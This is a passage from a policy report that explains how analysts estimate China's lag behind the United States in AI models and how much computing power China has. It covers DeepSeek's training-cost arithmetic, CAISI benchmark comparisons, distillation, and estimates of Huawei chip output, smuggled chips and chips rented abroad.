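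The size of the shortage is hard to measure because the agencies keep most workforce figures secret. Zegart was writing in 2021, before the current generation of models, and the agencies have had time to hire since. ODNI's staff losses in 2026 may have worsened the shortage, but they don't show how many AI specialists remain.

### A preference for secrets

Analysts trained on secret material may give too little weight to public sources. The House Intelligence Committee found in August that the agencies underuse them. Five years earlier, Zegart had proposed a separate agency for open-source intelligence, partly to raise the standing of that work.

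The preference for secret sources over public statements has good historical reasons behind it. Soviet leaders used propaganda to exaggerate their ICBM strength, so an analyst who believed their public statements would have overestimated the missile gap even further. Secret sources corrected the error. An officer who learned from that experience would reasonably trust satellite photographs more than public claims.

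Many Chinese AI companies publish their models, so if one claims that its new model matches the best American one, an analyst can download the new model and check, without an agent or a satellite. Intelligence agencies tend to treat public material as second-rate, which doesn't suit this kind of evidence. Analysts also do much of their work on classified networks with no connection to the public internet, so they need a separate computer, and usually permission, to run a Chinese model.

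### How much does openness help?

AI is in many ways far more open than Soviet rocketry was. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai publish papers about their methods and put the weights of many of their models online, so US analysts can run and test those models themselves.

Openness largely solves the problem of measuring what a released model can do, and release dates give a rough record of China's pace. Papers help analysts track improvements in algorithms, because analysts can read how a laboratory got more from the same chips and adjust their estimates. Openness also eases the staff shortage, since university researchers and private testing firms can do much of this work without clearances, provided that officials take the results seriously.

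A Chinese company's published weights don't reveal how many chips it owns, what it is training now or whether the Chinese military has a better version. The company can also leave out of its papers anything that would help a competitor, including any distillation from an American model. Nor do Chinese releases show an agency what Anthropic or OpenAI has developed but not released.

Companies that publish their models can also stop. They would have the most reason to do so once they, or the Chinese government, came to see their best models as strategic assets. An agency that had relied on downloading them would then need human sources and intercepts, which can take years to develop.

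## How do analysts judge a foreign model from outside?

An analyst judges a published foreign model by reading the developer's technical report, testing the model, finding an American model with about the same score and counting the months between the two release dates. The best-known case is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company linked to the hedge fund High-Flyer. It published a general-purpose model called V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model called R1 on 20 January 2025. The company's own papers contained most of what outsiders needed to judge the two models, but many people misread that information.

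### Checking DeepSeek's arithmetic

The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) has enough detail for an outsider to check its most surprising claim, which is that V3 took very little compute to train. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so V3 needed about

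6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek reported that the main stage of training took 2.664 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Each chip therefore averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly a third of what an H800 can do at the precision most laboratories then used. That is an ordinary rate, so the claim was believable. The formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) give a similar figure of about 2.5 million chip-hours for a model of this kind.

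Two shorter stages brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours. DeepSeek multiplied this by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get the famous figure of $5.576 million. The company said in the same paragraph that the figure covered only the official training of V3 and left out earlier research and trial experiments. It also excludes salaries and the training of R1.

A fair comparison would apply the same accounting to an American model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on the better H100 and performed about as well as V3 or worse. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $62 million, or 11 times V3's $5.6 million. Comparing the $5.6 million with an American company's annual budget of several billion dollars would instead show a gap of many hundreds of times, but most of that gap would be an accounting error.

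### Converting R1's score into months

DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base version further with reinforcement learning. In an early version, R1-Zero, the developers rewarded the model for correct final answers and for laying out its work in a set format, without showing it examples of good reasoning. The developers reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that R1-Zero's score on a well-known mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training.

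A score on one mathematics test reveals little about the overall lead. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into a single index. Its scores for R1 and the nearest American models were:

| Model | Developer | Release date | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 139.3 |
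| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 |

R1's score is about 45% of the way from o1-mini's score to o1's, and those two models came out 96 days apart. If American progress was steady between those releases, it reached R1's level about 43 days after o1-mini came out, around 25 October 2024. R1 came out 87 days after that date, so it was about three months behind.

Analysts can also divide the gap in points by the pace of progress. R1 scored 3.3 points below o1, and Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models improved by 14 points a year, so this method also gives a lag of about three months. The uncertainty in R1's score alone widens the estimate to between two and four months. Epoch AI's own series on American and Chinese models, which covers 2023 to 2025, never puts the lag below four months, so the choice of method can change the result by a month or so even when the scores come from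 the same organisation.

### Was the lead three months or eighteen?

DeepSeek's sudden fame wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks in early 2025, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). Congress responded on 16 April 2025, when the House Select Committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The committee's chairman called the company's app "a weapon in the Chinese Communist Party's arsenal" in the announcement, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025). The committee accused DeepSeek of training on material unlawfully obtained from American models, and demanded that Nvidia explain how its chips had reached DeepSeek.

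Daily AI Bites' *US-China AI War Escalates* also quotes an American AI executive who said the lead was "closer to three months", though some people in the industry put it at 18 months.

Epoch AI's scores suggest that the three-month figure was about right in January but out of date by April. OpenAI released o3 the day the committee published its report, and DeepSeek had not yet replaced R1. By then, nearly six months had passed since American models reached R1's level. The 18-month figure was further off, because the largest gap in Epoch AI's series is 14 months.

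### Did the agencies miss DeepSeek?

American agencies have not published what they expected from DeepSeek, so outsiders cannot tell whether they got it wrong. But public documents show what the agencies could have known. Two of V3's main money-saving techniques had already appeared in its predecessor, V2. The V3 report also mentioned that DeepSeek had used "one of the DeepSeek R1 series models" to improve V3's reasoning. An analyst who read the report in December 2024 would have learned of R1 about four weeks before its release. The analyst would also have seen the $5.6 million figure and what it excluded.

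DeepSeek's progress was still faster than usual. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, V3 should have needed about half the compute of Llama 3.1, which Meta had released five months earlier, but it needed only about a tenth. Llama may have been an inefficient model, which would explain part of the difference, and the sixfold estimate is very uncertain. R1's lag of three or four months was also well below Epoch AI's average of seven.

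The shock in early 2025 therefore seems to have come partly from unusually fast progress and largely from people misreading public documents. If an intelligence agency was surprised too, it probably had not read those documents closely enough, which is much easier to fix than a shortage of spies.

### What the American government's tests found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the American government. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told CAISI to evaluate the best Chinese models.

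CAISI published its first big comparison on 30 September 2025. It used 19 benchmarks to compare DeepSeek's R1, an updated R1 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every test. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said DeepSeek was "trailing far behind".

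How far V3.1 trailed American models depended on the test. In scores CAISI later reprinted, V3.1 got 89.0% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, compared with 90.2% for the best American model. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it got 40.0% compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. CAISI also tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released that November, and found it only modestly better than V3.1.

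In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks. It treated the models like students in an exam, giving each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumed that

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI found the values that best fit the results and rescaled them so that an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by 10. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time. V4's closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, so CAISI (2026) put the lag at about eight months.

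Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that the model matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025 in overall ability, which put it six months behind. In hacking, it was only four months behind, matching Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. The table gives some of CAISI's scores for both Chinese models, as percentages.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 | GLM-5.2 |
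|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 | 39 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 | 42 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | – | 46 | – |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 | 75 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 | 91 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 | 99 |

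In July, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested the hacking ability of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. This was CAISI's latest major test of a Chinese model. One task was a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 other tasks that involved attacking software, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so in an average of 20.

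The institutes did not give the lag in months. They based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on a single benchmark, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

CAISI's findings call for caution because it is part of a government that wants American AI to look strong. But it chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek's V4 before seeing the results, and it published findings that favored China. In 2025 it reported that an American model was 35% cheaper to use than DeepSeek's best, but it later found that V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

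CAISI has been unstable. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, complained in August that its head had left in April after four days in the job, and his successor after three months. Khanna (2026) also cited reports that the administration had blocked CAISI from publishing some assessments.

### Estimates of the American lead in 2026

Most recent estimates of America's lead are between three and nine months. Jake Sullivan, who was national security adviser under President Biden, put it at "somewhere in the order of six months or so" in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). He mainly credited American access to advanced chips. Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on technological competition, agreed at the same event that America was ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and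 neck".

DeepSeek wrote in its V4 paper that the model was about three to six months behind, according to *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Britain's AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave the widest range, three to 12 months, in a report summarised in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). In November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could be up to nine months.

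| Source | Date | Months behind | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 | Chinese models |
| Epoch AI | Since January 2026 | 4 on average | Best open-weight models |
| CFR, citing DeepSeek | April 2026 | 3 to 6 | DeepSeek V4 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | 8 | DeepSeek V4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | 6 overall, 4 in hacking | GLM-5.2 |
| The Decoder, citing AISI | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 | Open-weight models |
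| Khanna | August 2026 | 3 to 6 | Chinese models |
| The Harvard Crimson, citing Sullivan | October 2026 | 6 | Chinese frontier AI |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | Up to 9 | Chinese models |

These estimates are not independent. Sullivan and Khanna are politicians or former officials who may have taken their figures from published measurements, so their agreement with Epoch AI adds little evidence. The table cannot include some figures, such as the gap of about 3% reported in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), because a 3% difference in test scores could be one month's progress or a year's.

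The lag also grows by a month every month until a Chinese company releases a better model, then drops suddenly. The Associated Press reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July and ninth by mid-September. It fell because four American companies had released better models. Inferring a trend from two results is therefore risky. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* interpreted the eight-month lag CAISI reported for V4 as a sign that China was losing ground, but CAISI had found that the American lead tended to stay at around eight months.

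### The choice of test

DeepSeek V4 shows how much the choice of tests matters. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek published, V4 was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI added tests that DeepSeek had left out and estimated that V4 was eight months behind. In its results, V4 was within seven points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine tests and at least 33 points behind on the other three.

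Developers prefer tests on which their models do well. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, and that it beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. Easy tests also make models look closer in ability than they are. When GPT-5.5 scores 100% on school mathematics and V4 scores 97%, the test cannot show how much better GPT-5.5 would do on harder problems.

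A model's scores also depend on how the tester runs it. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and without it the scores were 5 to 10% lower. An agency that tested without the prompt would have underestimated the model.

### Which dates to count from

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. If a Chinese company matched o3 on 16 December 2025, it would be eight months behind if analysts counted from the release and almost 12 if they counted from the announcement.

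Converting points to months has a similar problem. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 index points and four months. But at the earlier pace of 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would equal almost seven months. The two figures can differ because progress comes in jumps and may have sped up.

### Distillation

Distillation makes a test score a poor guide to what a Chinese laboratory could achieve alone. The score still reflects what the model can do, since a model that learned its skills from Claude can use them. But if American companies stopped distillation, China's lag might grow even if it had the same chips and engineers.

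CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes how a developer can use a stronger model to write practice problems and worked solutions for a new model, remove bad data, or grade the new model's answers. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used Claude this way in more than 16 million exchanges. One outside estimate puts that at 150 to 400 billion tokens. Even a third of that would be 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used for one stage of R1's training.

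This is good evidence that distillation happens on a large scale, but it doesn't show how much distillation helps. To measure that, researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. They don't have the data or the hundreds of millions of dollars that CNAS thinks this would cost.

Test scores don't settle the question either. Chinese models do better on science and programming than on abstract puzzles, perhaps because those skills are easier to distil. But CNAS acknowledges that Chinese companies may have put more effort into skills that customers pay for. Chinese academics also reject the word "theft". Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a "widely accepted industry technique", and American companies do use it on their own models.

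### Leaked test questions

A model may reproduce memorized answers to a public test if the questions end up in its training data. CAISI therefore built a private test, PortBench. Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in programming. GLM-5.2 trailed the older Opus 4.6 by only four points on the public SWE-Bench Verified test, but by 18 points on PortBench.

That looks suspicious, but it doesn't prove that questions leaked. OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini scored 73% on the public test and 41% on PortBench, almost the same as GLM-5.2's 75% and 42%. Either OpenAI's model was also trained on the questions, or PortBench is harder for weaker models. A tester could find out which by writing new questions in the style of the public test and checking whether the scores fall.

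### Private models and military use

All of these methods require a model that the analyst can run, so they cannot measure the ones that Chinese laboratories keep private.

Tests also cannot show who uses a model or for what. The Chinese military can download DeepSeek's models as easily as anyone else, without a contract or delivery that a foreign agency might notice. It can then train them further on its own secret data, which may produce a system that behaves quite differently from the public one. CNAS reports that Unit 61716 of the People's Liberation Army, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese company on a system built on DeepSeek. Testing DeepSeek's public models could not have revealed that project or shown whether the system works.

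## How is China's computing power estimated?

Counting China's chips gives analysts a rough idea of what its laboratories could be building in secret, although better algorithms keep increasing how much each chip can do.

China's computing power comes from four groups of chips: those that Chinese companies imported legally, those made in China, those diverted to China in breach of export controls, and those in other countries that Chinese companies rent over the internet. Company accounts cover the legal imports fairly well. For the rest, analysts have to work from factory capacity, court cases, customs records and news reports.

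To add up different chips, analysts convert them into *H100-equivalents*. They divide a chip's peak speed, usually in 8-bit operations per second, by that of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, and Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.77. These ratios use theoretical speeds, which can overstate how well a chip performs in practice. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed only 60% as well as an H100, as McGuire noted in *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

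The fullest public count is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in spring 2026. In it, analyst Aqib Zakaria estimates that China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

### Chips imported legally

Nvidia and AMD, the main foreign suppliers, are listed companies that publish their sales, so legal imports are the easiest part of China's computing power to estimate. Zakaria put them at 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 395,000 to 570,000.

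Nvidia redesigned the chips it sold in China each time Washington tightened export rules. It sold the A100 there until October 2022, the A800 and H800 for about a year after that, and then the H20 until April 2025. The estimate of China's A100s is the least certain because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide, so analysts have to infer China's share. Nvidia made the later chips only for China, so analysts can count almost all of their sales toward China's total.

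The conversion to H100-equivalents causes a different problem, because it counts only processing speed. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, but each has only 15% of an H100's speed, so they count as 224,000 H100s. However, the H20 has unusually fast memory and may be better than an H100 at *inference*, which means running a finished model for its users. Estimating how many AI agents China could run at once therefore requires a different count from estimating how large a model it could train.

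President Trump reopened this channel in December 2025 by clearing sales of the more powerful H200. The Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese buyers, but BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that shipments so far were "trivial", as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). Shipments could rise quickly, because licences reportedly allow up to 75,000 chips per customer (King, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, 2026). An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so ten full orders would add 750,000 H100-equivalents and more than double the legal total.

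### Rival estimates of Huawei's output

Zakaria estimated that Chinese companies had made chips equivalent to 904,000 H100s, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei's Ascend chips account for more than three-quarters of that total, and the American government's figures for Huawei have varied widely.

On 12 June 2025, Kessler told a House subcommittee that Huawei's capacity to make Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000", as quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* and also reported in Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). He added that Congress should not take comfort from this, because China was catching up quickly.

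Six months later, an anonymous insider told Bloomberg that the White House expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, a far higher number. The House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted that estimate in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. The two official figures cover different years, and both could be right only if Huawei increased its output at least tenfold in a year. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* contrasted the officials' figure with Huawei's reported plan to make 600,000.

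Most outside estimates fall between the two official ones. People familiar with Huawei's plans described the 600,000 figure as roughly double the 2025 level, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, projected 805,000 Ascend chips of all types for 2025, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. In the newest detailed estimate, Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at 800,000 in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026.

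| Source | Year | Huawei's output |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Law, citing Kessler | 2025 | No more than 200,000 Ascends |
| McGuire, citing SemiAnalysis | 2025 | 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips |
| McGuire, citing people familiar with Huawei's plans | 2025 | 300,000 to 400,000 |
| The Decoder, citing SemiAnalysis | 2025 | 805,000 Ascends |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 Ascends |
| Gulf News, on Huawei's plan | 2026 | 600,000 910Cs |
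| McGuire | 2026 | 1 million, or 2 million in his high case |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million Ascends |
| House Select Committee on China, on officials' reported estimate | 2026 | "A few million" 910Cs |

McGuire, a critic of chip sales to China, called 800,000 chips in 2025 a "very aggressive" assumption. It later became Epoch AI's central estimate.

### Why the Huawei estimates differ

Some of the variation in estimates comes from counting different things. A *die* is the piece of silicon that does the computing, and each 910C chip contains two. The up to 1.6 million dies Huawei plans to make in 2026 would therefore be enough for at most 800,000 910Cs, and mistaking dies for chips would double that figure.

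The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC also illicitly made nearly 3 million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs. These dies count toward what Huawei can deliver, but not toward what Chinese factories can make. Kessler spoke of "production capacity", so he may have meant only Chinese factories. That could explain part of the fourfold gap between his figure and Epoch AI's.

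The choice between factory capacity and memory supply matters most. To estimate from factories, an analyst starts with the number of silicon wafers the plant can process:

910Cs per year = 12 × W × N × Y / 2

W is wafers per month, N is the number of dies that fit on a wafer, and Y is the yield, or the share of dies that work. The formula divides by 2 because each chip contains two dies. About 80 of Huawei's large dies fit on a standard wafer. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC, Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. If SMIC gave Huawei 20,000 wafers a month, Huawei would have enough dies for 2.9 million 910Cs a year at a 30% yield, or 5.8 million at a 60% yield. Officials have not published their method, but an analyst who looked only at factories could easily arrive at "a few million".

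Those dies can't be used without memory. AI chips normally need *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory dies, and the United States restricted its export to China in December 2024. For that reason, according to McGuire, SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. The same firm also projected 805,000, so estimates can change a lot even within one group of analysts.

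Epoch AI built its 2026 estimate from the memory that Huawei could obtain:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of the total therefore depends on a chip that doesn't use HBM. The figure for that chip comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. The main outside support for the total is another such report, in the Wall Street Journal, which said Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units. Huawei may be the original source of both figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

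The source of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in Huawei's chips is also uncertain. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November, and that Huawei was shipping chips with HBM whose maker it had not named. If that memory is foreign, Huawei's output will fall when the supply runs out, but if it is Chinese, domestic production is further ahead than outsiders have been able to confirm.

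The estimates also depend on the type of chip. Epoch AI's 1.5 million units equal 880,000 H100s, while three million 910Cs would equal 2.3 million. David Feith cites a much lower Institute for Progress estimate, which puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s. If a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, as a B200 does, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. The highest estimate of Huawei's 2026 output is therefore about 15 times the lowest.

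The officials' estimate of a "few million" chips was probably too high, because nobody has identified enough memory for that many. They were counting 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects only 430,000 of those. Kessler's estimate of 200,000 was probably too low if he meant every Ascend chip. The government may therefore have made large errors in opposite directions within six months.

### Chips diverted to China

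Analysts extrapolate from known smuggling cases to estimate how many AI chips reach China illegally. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

CNAS modelled two smuggling routes. Smugglers can use shell companies to buy small batches of chips from resellers in third countries, or set up a real cloud company abroad, place large orders with server makers and send some of the chips on to China. CNAS gave each unknown, such as the number of front companies, a range of plausible values. It then ran a *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer picks a random value from every range, calculates a total and repeats this many times. The spread of totals gave CNAS its range, which can only be as good as its assumptions about the inputs.

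They also looked for controlled chips on sale in China and found 132 listings on three online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. That is close to their median estimate, but sellers may exaggerate their stock, and several may advertise the same chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has better evidence because American prosecutors had by then brought much larger cases. Known allegations up to the end of 2025 come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for almost 90% of that. One is a criminal case over $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers. Prosecutors allege that the defendants conspired to ship the servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia, but the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth there.

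To get from known cases to a total, analysts must guess how much smuggling remains hidden:

total smuggled = known smuggling / detection rate

A known count of 200,000 smuggled chips implies a total of 250,000 if investigators have detected 80% of all smuggling, and 2 million if they have detected 10%. Epoch AI assumed a detection rate in roughly that range, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch AI combined this method with an estimate from the Chinese resale market and estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

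A single case can change such estimates considerably. Zakaria raised his median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news of the Super Micro case broke. Any chips from that case that reached China had arrived months before the news.

### How many chips are in 1.5 gigawatts?

The highest recent figure, given in electrical power, comes from *No Red Flags*, which Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote for SemiAnalysis. It reported on 4 December that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China.

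The public evidence for these estimates comes from customs records. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports exporting to China. The figures differ because Taiwan records where a shipment is going, while China records where the goods were made. If a Taiwanese server passes through Malaysia on its way to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan.

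Those records also include ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, so the mismatch alone does not prove smuggling. Prices are better evidence, because shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far more than an ordinary server costs.

Converting gigawatts into a number of chips requires an assumption about power per chip. An H100 is rated at up to 700 watts and a B200 at about 1,000. The table uses twice the rated power, on the assumption that the rest of the server, the network and the cooling together use as much power as the chip.

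| Type of chip | What the 1.5 gigawatts covers | Power per chip | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All H100s | Whole data centre | 1.4 kW | 1.1 million | 1.1 million |
| All B200s | Whole data centre | 2 kW | 750,000 | 1.9 million |
| All H100s | Chips alone | 0.7 kW | 2.1 million | 2.1 million |
| All B200s | Chips alone | 1 kW | 1.5 million | 3.8 million |

The table's lower rows would be hard to reconcile with other evidence. Nanos and colleagues found at least $11 billion of suspect trade in public statistics for 2026. If all of it went to China as $400,000 servers with eight B200s each, it would amount to 220,000 chips, equivalent to 550,000 H100s. Adding Epoch AI's 660,000 for earlier years gives 1.2 million, close to the first row.

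SemiAnalysis's smuggling estimate is at least eight times CNAS's, but the two aren't directly comparable. CNAS estimated the chips smuggled in 2024 alone, while SemiAnalysis's gigawatt figure covers everything that had reached China by late 2026, including more powerful chips that were hardly available in 2024. CNAS also gave a median with a wide range, whereas "more than 1.5 gigawatts" is a minimum. Both could be right if smuggling grew quickly in 2025 and 2026.

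Other researchers trace individual buyers. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to identify universities and research institutes that probably acquired restricted chips. Such records can prove that a particular buyer exists, but they reveal little about the total because most buyers have no reason to publish their purchases.

### Who checks where the chips are?

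The Bureau of Industry and Security can send an officer to see whether a buyer still has the goods. It made 1,840 of these *end-use checks* in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, about 88% of them by officers stationed abroad, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

BIS had only 12 such officers in June 2025 and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) puts the number at 11 and notes that dozens of countries had no officer assigned to them. With 12 officers, each would have made about 135 checks in the year, or more than two a week, often in several countries. Those checks covered every kind of controlled product, not just AI chips.

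The number has since grown. Kessler (2026) told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas and asked for 65. He described BIS's enforcement resources as "spread too thin".

More officers would help, but they can only confirm where a chip is on the day they visit. The owner can ship it to China a week later. Counting also takes time because a single data centre may hold tens of thousands of chips.

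Nvidia made the chips, but on 3 December its chief executive, Jensen Huang, could not or would not tell senators how many had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting them, as McGuire reported in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026).

### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese company can rent time on chips in Malaysia or the United States without moving them. This was generally legal until November 2026, so there are few court cases to count. The cloud companies that own the chips also do not say how many they rent to Chinese customers. Zakaria asked the four biggest American providers, and none would tell him.

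He built his estimate from reported data centre projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, plus an allowance for undiscovered deals. The result was about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

King instead estimated a minimum and a maximum. For the minimum, she added up the rentals that journalists and companies had reported and got 670,000 H100-equivalents. For the maximum, she started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, then subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that do not rent out chips, and the computing power that American frontier laboratories use. That left about 9 million available to rent. China certainly does not rent all of them, and King thinks the true figure is probably near her minimum, but no public record rules out a number several times higher.

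Rented chips matter for training as well as for everyday use. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Zakaria, by contrast, doubted that Chinese companies could use distant data centres for large training runs, because sending data that far causes delays. Far less is known about rentals inside the United States. Carnegie suspects that Chinese companies avoid American data centres because the US government can collect intelligence there more easily.

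In November, BIS banned Chinese companies from renting large quantities of chips they are not allowed to buy. If the rule works, China's rented computing power should shrink. Companies that keep renting will have a new reason to conceal it by using foreign subsidiaries, which would make the remaining rentals harder to count.

### Checking the total

Satellite images can help check estimates of how many chips are in China, because analysts can estimate a data centre's power supply from its cooling equipment and electrical substation. But a 100-megawatt site could hold about 71,000 H100s or 50,000 B200s, and the B200s together would have almost twice the computing power. If the building is half empty, both chip counts are double the true number.

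A government trying to hide its computing power could also spread it over many ordinary buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking chips through the supply chain to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, while developers are getting better at training one model across several sites.

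Another check is to estimate how many chips China's AI companies would need for the models they train and run. Nick Corvino did this for ChinaTalk without seeing Zakaria's result and also got about 2.8 million. He called his method less precise and said both men could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

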